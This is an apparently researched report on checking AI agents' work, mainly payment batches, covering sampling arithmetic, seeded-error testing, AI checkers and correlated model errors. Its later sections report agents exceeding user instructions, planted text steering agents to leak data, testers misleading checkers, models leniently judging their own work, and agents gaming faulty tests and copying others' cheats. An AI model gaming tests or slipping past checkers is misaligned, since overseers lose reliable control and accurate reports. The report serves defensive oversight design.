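Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In spring 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The judge also found that three plaintiffs had no standing, since Cigna had produced evidence that their insurance claims were not denied through PxDx. But the judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members to go forward.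 The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement, but the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

That ruling came before any trial and tested whether the plaintiffs' allegations could support a case, so the court has not decided what Cigna's doctors did. In August 2026 the two named plaintiffs and Cigna jointly asked for more time (*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION*, 2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million people.

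### From single items to a batch of 2,000

Participants in the four studies judged one answer, program, message or command at a time, usually with the evidence available. None were asked to approve hundreds of actions together from a summary. Applying the studies' catch rates to a payment batch therefore involves some guesswork, since some of the differences could raise the rate and others could lower it.

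Some differences between reviewing payments and reviewing code favour the payment reviewer. Comparing an account number with the one in the supplier file takes less judgement than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code, and an experienced accounts clerk may know the suppliers. Real money is also at stake, which may encourage closer checking. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks had felt unimportant and that serious work would have received more checking. A good clerk with the source record beside each payment line and enough time to read them all might well find more than half of the ten errors.

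Reviewers of large batches probably catch a smaller share of errors than people in the experiments did, mainly because they have less time for each item. In the third browser study, people who found an error with the faster interface took almost four minutes per answer. At four minutes each, 2,000 payments would take 133 hours to review. Few companies would pay for even a 30-second look at every line each week. Errors are also harder to catch in these batches because they are rarer than in the experiments and the lines are more alike.

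Reviewers could get worse at catching errors the longer they use AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on AI gradually erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Their position paper draws on other researchers' work, and the experiments described here were too short to test the idea. The browser studies, for example, lasted an hour per participant. But a clerk who no longer drafts payments will have fewer chances to learn which suppliers share a warehouse or often send the same invoice twice.

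A company could plan by trying several catch rates on the invented batch. The table assumes that the reviewer examines every line and its sources, and has the same chance of catching each error, independently of the others.

| Catch rate | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.5 | Over 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 39% | 3.9 | 99% | Less than 0.01% |
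| 13.6% | 1.4 | 77% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 0.5 | 40% | Practically zero |

It is optimistic to assume that a reviewer's chance of catching one error is independent of whether they catch the others. The programmers' results varied so much from task to task that some kinds of error must be far harder to see than others, and a reviewer who never thinks of comparing account numbers will miss all four swapped accounts. A company can better estimate its own staff's catch rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue.

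Even a mediocre reviewer has a good chance of finding at least one of the ten errors, but finding all of them is unlikely at any of these rates, so the reviewer's response to the first error matters a great deal. If a reviewer finds a duplicate payment, deletes that line and approves the rest, nine wrong payments will go to the bank. The reviewer could instead return the whole batch and ask for a search of the payment history, which would also reveal the other duplicate.

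## How many items in a batch must a reviewer open?

A reviewer with an hour to approve 2,000 payments can open 120 of them if each takes 30 seconds. Whether 120 is enough depends mainly on how many payments are wrong and how often the reviewer recognises an error in a payment they open.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a program draws n lines at random from a batch of N. Each wrong line has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out. If the batch contains D wrong lines, the chance that they all stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore about:

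1 − (1 − n/N)^D

This is an approximation because the sample size is fixed, so when one wrong line is left out, the next is slightly more likely to be included. For the sample sizes used here, the exact answer differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The invented batch has 2,000 lines (N), of which 10 are wrong (D). If the reviewer opens 60 lines, the chance of opening at least one wrong line is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. About three times in four, the reviewer would see 60 correct payments and have no reason to object. To have a 95% chance of opening a wrong line, the reviewer would need to open about 518 lines.

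The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If c is the probability that a reviewer catches an error on a line they have opened, the chance of noticing at least one error is about 1 − (1 − c × n/N)^D. Catch rates in the experiments ranged from about one in seven to two in three, and the table uses 40% as an illustration.

| Lines opened | Time at 30 seconds a line | Chance of opening a wrong line | Chance of noticing an error | Errors left if the reviewer removes only those noticed |
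|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 minutes | 26% | 11% | 9.9 |
| 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 65% | 34% | 9.6 |
| 518 | 4 hours 19 minutes | 95% | 66% | 9.0 |
| 1,295 | 10 hours 48 minutes | Over 99.9% | 95% | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100% | 99% | 6.0 |

The result of this formula depends only on the product of c and n, so a reviewer who opens twice as many items by reading faster, but catches half the share of the errors in them, gets the same result.

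Auditors have a name for the part of the problem that a bigger sample cannot fix. In the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator for public-company audits, "nonsampling risk" includes the possibility that an auditor examines a document and fails to recognise the misstatement in it. The PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments on AI-prepared work suggest that a company should measure it instead. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.)

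### Rejecting a batch and cleaning it

One noticed error can justify rejecting the whole batch, because deleting only the errors noticed leaves most of the ten in place. As the table shows, about nine remain after the reviewer checks 518 lines, and six remain even after all 2,000.

A company should therefore decide in advance what happens after the first error. Auditors estimate how much is wrong in the items they did not open. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor examines every twentieth item out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole population. By the same method, one error in 60 lines suggests about 33 in the invented batch. The true number is ten, but the estimate is still a better guide than assuming that the reviewer has found the only error. The PCAOB also asks auditors to consider the cause of each error, which can help them find others. For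 example, someone who investigates a payment whose bank details were swapped with another's will soon find the other payment.

A sample with no errors is easy to overrate. The PCAOB's standard gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate failures in up to 5% of cases and finds none in 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%, because if it were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only about one time in 20. But 5% of the invented batch is 100 wrong payments. Finding no errors in 60 payments is good evidence that the batch contains fewer than 100 errors, but poor evidence that it contains fewer than ten. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors they open, the same result is good evidence only that there are fewer than about 240.

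The auditor in that example is deciding whether a control works well enough to rely on, not whether to release any of the items. A payment reviewer who also opens 60 items accepts the auditor's tolerance for error, which the company may not accept for its payments.

The PCAOB notes that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs unless the population is very small. If one payment in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 26% chance of containing an error, whether the batch holds 2,000 payments or 20,000. This holds only if the error rate stays the same. If the larger batch has only ten errors, the same number as the smaller one, the chance falls to 3%.

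### Repeated errors and types of action

Sampling is much better at catching a mistake that an agent repeats. Suppose a shifted column in the supplier list gives 300 of the 2,000 payments the wrong account number. A random sample of 19 lines has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If the reviewer notices 40% of the errors they open, they need to open 49 lines for a 95% chance of noticing at least one, which takes about 25 minutes. The calculation again assumes an independent chance of noticing each error, so it does not apply to a reviewer who never compares account numbers.

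An agent often uses one method for each type of action, so a repeated mistake may affect only one type. Consider a batch of 1,900 address changes, 80 refunds and 20 account closures, in which the agent has miscalculated 24 of the refunds. A random sample of 60 from the whole batch would include two or three refunds on average. A reviewer who notices 40% of the errors in the items they open would have a 25% chance of noticing the problem. More than half of the samples would contain no account closures.

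The reviewer could instead open all 20 closures, 25 refunds chosen at random and 15 address changes. That is still 60 lines, but the chance of noticing a wrong refund rises to about 96%. Address changes would get less attention, so an isolated mistake there would probably be missed. A company can accept that if a wrong address is easier to correct than a closed account.

Auditors call dividing items into similar groups and sampling each group "stratification". The PCAOB allows this if they project each group's results separately. According to ISA 530, an international standard quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, auditors often divide a population by monetary value so they can direct more effort to the larger items.

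An agent's stated confidence can also define the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that groups a model's outputs by reported confidence and draws a random sample from each group. The estimate of overall accuracy is valid even if the model is overconfident, because each group is sampled at random and weighted by its size. If the company skipped the high-confidence group, the estimate would no longer be protected against overconfidence.

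### Choosing lines by risk

Many reviewers prefer to open the items that look riskiest. They can choose them by value, novelty (such as a changed bank account) or rule exceptions (such as duplicate invoices).

Value is the easiest basis to justify for choosing which items to open. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself exceed the misstatement they can tolerate. Suppose the 40 largest payments in the invented batch total £1,000,000. Opening them takes 20 minutes and covers a third of the money, whereas 40 random lines would cover about £60,000 on average.

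Choosing lines by risk would find only two of the ten errors, the duplicates, because they break a rule. Sixty random lines would contain 0.3 of the ten errors on average, so the rule is far better at finding duplicates. Of these methods, though, only random sampling has any chance of finding the other eight errors.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a more formal method, which uses a confidence score to audit as few AI decisions as possible while keeping uncorrected errors, as a share of all decisions, within a chosen limit. The guarantee assumes that the auditor corrects every error they receive. Suppose the limit is 1%, 3% of decisions are wrong, and the method sends two thirds of those errors to the auditor. The other third, 1% of decisions, escapes as planned. If the auditor catches only 40% of the errors they receive, another 1.2% will escape, bringing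 the total to 2.2%, more than double the limit.

### Monetary-unit sampling

Monetary-unit sampling selects payments at random but gives larger payments a greater chance of selection. The sampler treats every euro in the batch as a separate item and opens the payment that contains each selected euro. Ciferi, an online audit guide, gives the example of a €100,000 invoice, which has 100,000 chances of selection, compared with 500 for a €500 invoice.

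To select about 60 payments from the invented batch, a program divides the £3,000,000 total by 60 to get an interval of £50,000. It picks a random starting point below £50,000, say £17,300, and adds up the payments in order. It then selects the payments that contain the 17,300th pound, the 67,300th, the 117,300th and so on. A £1,500 payment has a 3% chance of selection and a £25,000 payment has a 50% chance. The program always selects payments of £50,000 or more.

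The method is better at catching overpayments than underpayments. Suppose the two wrong amounts in the batch are a £1,500 invoice entered as £5,500 and a £5,500 invoice entered as £1,500. The overpayment has an 11% chance of selection, but the underpayment has only 3%, because the error made the payment smaller. An invoice that the agent left out has no chance of selection, so a test for omissions has to start from the list of invoices due.

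### Who draws the sample

Even if a company has good rules for flagging lines, a reviewer should always open some random lines from the remainder, because these show how much the rules miss. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves upper limits on such misses, using a random sample of the items that a selector left out. Suppose the rules flag 60 payments and a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 200 random lines from the other 1,940. The company can then be 95% confident that fewer than 28 of the 1,940 are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the wrong lines they open, the limit rises to 72. If the company used those 200 lines to design the rules, these limits will be too low.

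Dishonest people can also exploit fixed rules. *Queue & AI* (2026), a study of AI in workflows, points out that adversaries who learn a fixed review threshold can concentrate their attacks just below it. If the reviewer opens every payment above £20,000, a fraudster can send invoices for £19,900. Opening 60 random lines per batch gives each such invoice a 3% chance of review, so after 20 of them there is a 46% chance that a reviewer has opened at least one.

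The agent should not choose which lines the reviewer opens, even if it is honest. An agent that misread the delivery records will think the affected payments are correct and offer other lines for inspection. The agent also should not know the selection before it finishes the batch. The approval service can draw the line numbers after it has stored its fixed copy of the batch.

Reviewers who choose their own items may start at the top. If the screen loads payments 50 at a time and a reviewer inspects only the first load, the other 1,950 have no chance of being selected, which breaks the PCAOB's rule that every item should have one. Taking every tenth line from a random start is better, but Ciferi warns that the interval can coincide with a pattern in the list, such as a month-end adjustment on every tenth invoice. Choosing line numbers at random avoids this problem.

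### Seeded errors and airport screening

All these calculations depend on the catch rate, which the company can measure by planting errors in batches and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports have the most experience with this method. Their X-ray software projects stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and records whether the screener reports them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, write that the fake threats make targets less rare, give screeners regular feedback and let airports measure screeners' performance.

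*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* sets rules for software that tests security screeners with fake threat images. The software must give no sign that a fake is coming, and it must show the screener afterwards whether one was present. Only authorised people may manage the system, and a designated administrator is responsible for its configuration. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

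The largest test of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added fakes to 2.9% of bag images. Screeners who found more of the fakes also found more of the real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security in nearly 1,200 covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes, so a company should expect its seeded errors to overstate the share of real errors its reviewers catch.

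Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a similar test for people who review AI agents' work at the companies developing them. They also cite clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients. Researchers have already planted flaws to test these companies' automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

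### How many seeded errors a company needs

If a reviewer catches a share c of m seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/m). If the reviewer catches 40% of 25 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 21% to 59%. With the same 40% catch rate, the range narrows to 30% to 50% for 100 seeded errors and 35% to 45% for 400.

Comparing reviewers with one another takes more fakes. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. On average, a screener had to see 125 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person. A finance team can gather 100 results for its review process fairly soon, but it should be slow to discipline anyone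 over them.

Where the company puts the seeded errors determines what it measures. If it scatters them across the whole batch, a reviewer who opens 518 lines and catches 40% of the errors on them will find only about 10% of the seeded errors, because most are on lines nobody opened. That figure measures the whole process, so to measure the catch rate on opened lines, the company has to put the errors in the sample. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a weekly sample of 518 lines would contain 15 seeded errors, and the company would have 100 results in about seven weeks. With a weekly sample of 60 lines, three of them seeded, it would need 34 weeks.

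The company should also count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. They recommend a standard measure from psychology, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct lines has a d′ of about 1.65, as does one who catches 79% and wrongly flags 20%. Both are equally good at telling errors from correct lines, but the second flags more readily and would flag about 400 correct payments in the invented batch instead of 100. Gan and Gan calculate that testing a reviewer on 100 wrong and 100 correct cases gives an estimate of d′ with a standard error of about 0.25.

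### Keeping seeded errors away from the bank

A fake payment seeded in a batch could become a real one, so the safest design keeps seeded errors out of the batch file. The approval service stores the real batch and shows the reviewer a practice copy of the sample with a few lines altered. When the reviewer has finished, the service reveals the alterations and shows the true version of those lines for review. Airport screeners do the same when they re-examine a bag without the fake weapon that was projected onto its image. The reviewer approves the real batch only after checking the true lines, and the service calculates the digest from that file alone.

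The release program can also keep a list of seeded lines and refuse any file that contains one. For system commands, the company should seed errors only in a copy of the review screen that isn't connected to live servers. The person who manages the seeding should not be the reviewer or the agent's owner, and the agent should not have access to the list.

### Objections to seeding

The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Planted errors in documents can be just as obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors inserted into ten research papers. AI models immediately reached the top of the scale on the first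 version, and making it harder required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A payments team could likewise leave a delivery record out of the practice copy, which would imitate the case of the undelivered goods better than a misspelled supplier name would.

Seeded errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that the company plants, as Gan and Gan point out. A reviewer who catches every seeded duplicate may still miss swapped accounts. Reviewers may also come to recognise seeded errors that are reused. The airport's screeners found more fakes as the years passed, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had begun to recognise the images.

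Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes the results too optimistic. Buser and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that a screener who hears that no fake is present may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A payment reviewer who knows that each sample contains three seeded errors may likewise stop looking after the third, so the number should vary and sometimes be zero.

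### Dividing the reviewer's hours

Suppose the company gives its reviewer five hours a week and a program has already matched every line. Investigating the 50 flagged lines takes half that time. The other two and a half hours are enough to review 300 randomly chosen lines at 30 seconds each.

But in 30 seconds a reviewer can only compare records. If a warehouse employee has falsified the delivery records for the two missing deliveries, both payments will be among the roughly 1,950 lines that passed every match. The 300 random lines have a 28% chance of including at least one of them, but even then the reviewer will see a delivery record that looks correct.

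Phoning the department that ordered the goods might take ten minutes, so the reviewer could make 15 such checks in the same two and a half hours. If the reviewer chose the payments at random, the chance of checking either false delivery would be about 1.5%. It makes more sense to use most of the checks on payments where a false record is easier to create, such as those for deliveries that one employee both received and recorded, and to choose the rest at random.

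## Does a second reviewer help, and can it be another AI model?

The company could also pay a second person to review the same batch. The second reviewer will find fewer additional errors if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors, so together they catch 91%.

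Two people with the same training who look at the same screen will probably overlook some of the same things. A correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, both miss m² of them in the first case and m in the second. A correlation of ρ puts the figure that fraction of the way from one to the other:

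share missed by both = m² + ρ × (m − m²)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195 of errors, so it catches about 80%. The second reviewer catches 70% of all errors but only 35% of those the first reviewer missed.

A 40% catch rate is closer to what people achieved in the experiments on AI-prepared work. If both reviewers examine every line of the invented batch at that rate, they find this many of the ten errors on average:

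| Correlation between misses | Errors the pair finds | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0% |

Reviewers who have time for only part of the batch should usually read different lines. A second reviewer will catch 40 of every 100 errors on lines nobody has read, but on lines the first reviewer has already read, they will catch only 24 per 100 that the first reviewer missed, or fewer if the two tend to miss the same errors. A second reading makes more sense for a few very large payments, where one missed error would be expensive.

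### Checking after another person

People may also try less hard when they know that somebody else is doing the same check, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024) looked for it in two experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. The team members' computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

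In the first experiment, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found on average 3.6 of every nine targets (40%), and pairs found 6.4 (71%). Two people working independently would be expected to find about 64% between them, so there was no sign of loafing. Team members also spent about as long on each image as people working alone.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed a partner had made. The marks were all correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving the last nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors averaged 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Pairs still found 6.1 of the last nine targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

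Seeing the marks therefore made second inspectors quicker than first inspectors without removing the benefit of having two people. On those last nine targets, pairs did about equally well with the marks hidden (70%) and shown (67%). But the marks shown to second inspectors came from a script, and the real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector might have worked harder after seeing a partner miss that many.

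Reviewers might loaf more when they have other tasks to do. Cymek describes an earlier study with Manzey in which participants had three tasks to do at once. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked substantially less. A finance manager who approves batches between meetings is probably more like these participants than like someone who spends an hour searching images.

### Checking after a machine

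Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half the students worked alone. The other half saw red marks around defects that a robot arm had supposedly found, though the marks were again scripted. The marks showed every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five of the last 24.

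People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups had uncovered almost all of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to trust the robot looked at defects without noticing them. With only 42 people and five defects, the size of the difference is uncertain. If the difference is real, a company could not detect the problem by measuring how long its reviewers spend on each line, but it might by planting errors for them to find.

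Still, if people left the robot's correct marks in place, the two together found about 98% of the 96 defects, compared with about 80% for people alone. The loss came entirely from places the robot had left unmarked.

For the payment batch, these results suggest showing reviewers any problems that a program or another reviewer has found, but withholding assurances that a line is fine until they have made their own decision. The case for withholding assurances is stronger when they come from an agent that is usually right than from a person, since the experiment with human partners found little difference between hiding and showing marks.

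### An AI checker that ignores the agent's explanations

Software companies have begun to replace human approvals with AI checkers, models that approve or block another model's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first let through low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A separate model judges the rest before they run.

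This checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might make a bad action seem acceptable, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker could have planted instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the checker became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

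The checker first runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower second step then has the model reason about each flagged action. In March 2026, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, while the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second step also raised the miss rate for dangerous actions, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's instructions. The 17% represents nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

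In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A payment checker could make a similar mistake by treating an approved invoice as proof that the goods arrived.

A payment checker would also need more information than this design provides. Anthropic accepts that its checker can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, but the company needs to know this about bank details. The checking software should therefore fetch the source records itself, as a matching program does, and leave out any free text that might contain instructions. If such a checker had the same 0.4% false-alarm rate, it would flag about eight of the 1,990 correct payments.

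### Test results for AI checkers

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, human testers stopped 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. This score is higher than in the March test, but that does not prove that the checker had improved, because these commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 actions in the March test were overreach by an agent trying to help.

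In the August results, requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, or 5%, a smaller share than they caught overall.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are better evidence about ordinary use than a staged command, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

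Two outside organisations tested the checker against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, and the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a set Anthropic had never received, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had prepared for.

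Trajectory Labs tested whether text planted in web pages and other material could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, which uses a checker. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar checker called Auto-review. This difference is weak evidence of which checker is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models without a checker. For OpenAI's model, the rate without a checker was 19.03%, so Auto-review appears to have stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

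*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The coding agent acts freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any request to act outside it. In a typical set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a help page for developers, the feature changes who reviews a request but leaves the agent's restrictions in place. A payment agent with an AI checker should likewise keep its draft-only credentials.

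Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of those in which planted text tried to make the agent leak secrets or run an attacker's code. Anthropic's 83% in March is lower than the first figure, but it came from real cases, on which Anthropic's checker did worse than on artificial ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August and extended it to most of its apps in October, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

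None of these tests measured whether a model can find an ordinary mistake in a batch of payments. A payment with swapped bank details doesn't look suspicious on its own, unlike a command that deletes a database.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one AI model prepares a batch and another checks it, the checker may miss some of the preparer's errors, because both models could misread the same invoice in the same way.

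Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. Mistakes were more alike among models from the same company. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

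Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges:

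k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The test counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. Those people disagreed about some of the sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. Invoice amounts leave less room for such differences in interpretation.

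The errors of the newest models in these studies overlapped even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. If two payment checkers each missed 8% of errors with that correlation, both would miss the same 4.8% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.6%.

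Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between these leading models and small, openly available ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Low overlap is useful in a second checker, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. If one of them wrongly flagged a third of correct payments, the reviewer would have more than 600 false alarms to investigate. An ordinary matching program is a better second checker because it doesn't interpret anything.

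Research on weaker models suggests that a checker from another model family can still help with particular faults. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models on factual questions that included misleading cues, such as a false appeal to authority. It found that adding a larger checker from the same family raised accuracy on the authority questions from 66.5% to 74.0%, and that a chain with a checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue.

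### Models that review their own work

When AI reviews code written by an AI agent, at least one review usually comes from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million code changes submitted by AI agents. Of these, 248,641 received an AI review, and 208,145 of those had at least one review from the same product. One product can run several models, so the model that reviewed the code may not be the one that wrote it.

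A model may be lenient towards work that appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. The action appeared either earlier in the conversation as the model's own work or in a new conversation as material from the user. Models tended to rate the same action more favourably when it appeared as their own work. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a harmful planted instruction.

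Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work in the same conversation, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. A company that asks its payment agent to double-check a batch before submitting it is therefore relying on a reviewer in the conditions where the bias is strongest. It can avoid much of the bias with little extra effort by giving the finished batch to a checker in a fresh conversation.

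It is less clear whether models also prefer their own writing style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested ranked its own medical answers more favourably than other models ranked them, and hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a general preference for model-written text but detected no extra preference for a model's own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of models favouring their own family. Any such preference matters less for payments than for essays, because comparing account numbers doesn't involve judging style.

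A second review by the same model can catch problems the first missed. When one model reviewed twice in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of all the problems it found appeared in both reviews. If the two reviews found equal numbers of problems, each missed about a quarter of the total. Some of these misses therefore came from chance variation between runs, and a repeat review can catch them. A repeat is less likely to help where the model consistently misunderstands something.

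### Rejected work that other agents copy

A company may have several agents prepare parts of one batch while another checks their work. Even when the checker correctly rejects a bad entry, the entry can remain where the other agents will read it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what happens when they do.

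Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

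Vaid then had an AI reviewer read each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated anyway. The reviewer used the same model as the agents, which complicates the worry that the two would share blind spots. The model often cheated when its task was to pass the test, but it caught the cheat almost every time when its task was to judge the work.

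The cheating could also continue on later work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. The comparison group that had started with an empty record cheated 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

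Payment agents could face a similar temptation if the matching program blocks any payment without a delivery record. One agent might attach an unrelated delivery note to clear the block, and others might read the log and do the same. Vaid's results suggest starting each batch with fresh agents and keeping failed attempts out of the records that preparers can read, though Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the copying. Early warnings helped, but 82% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

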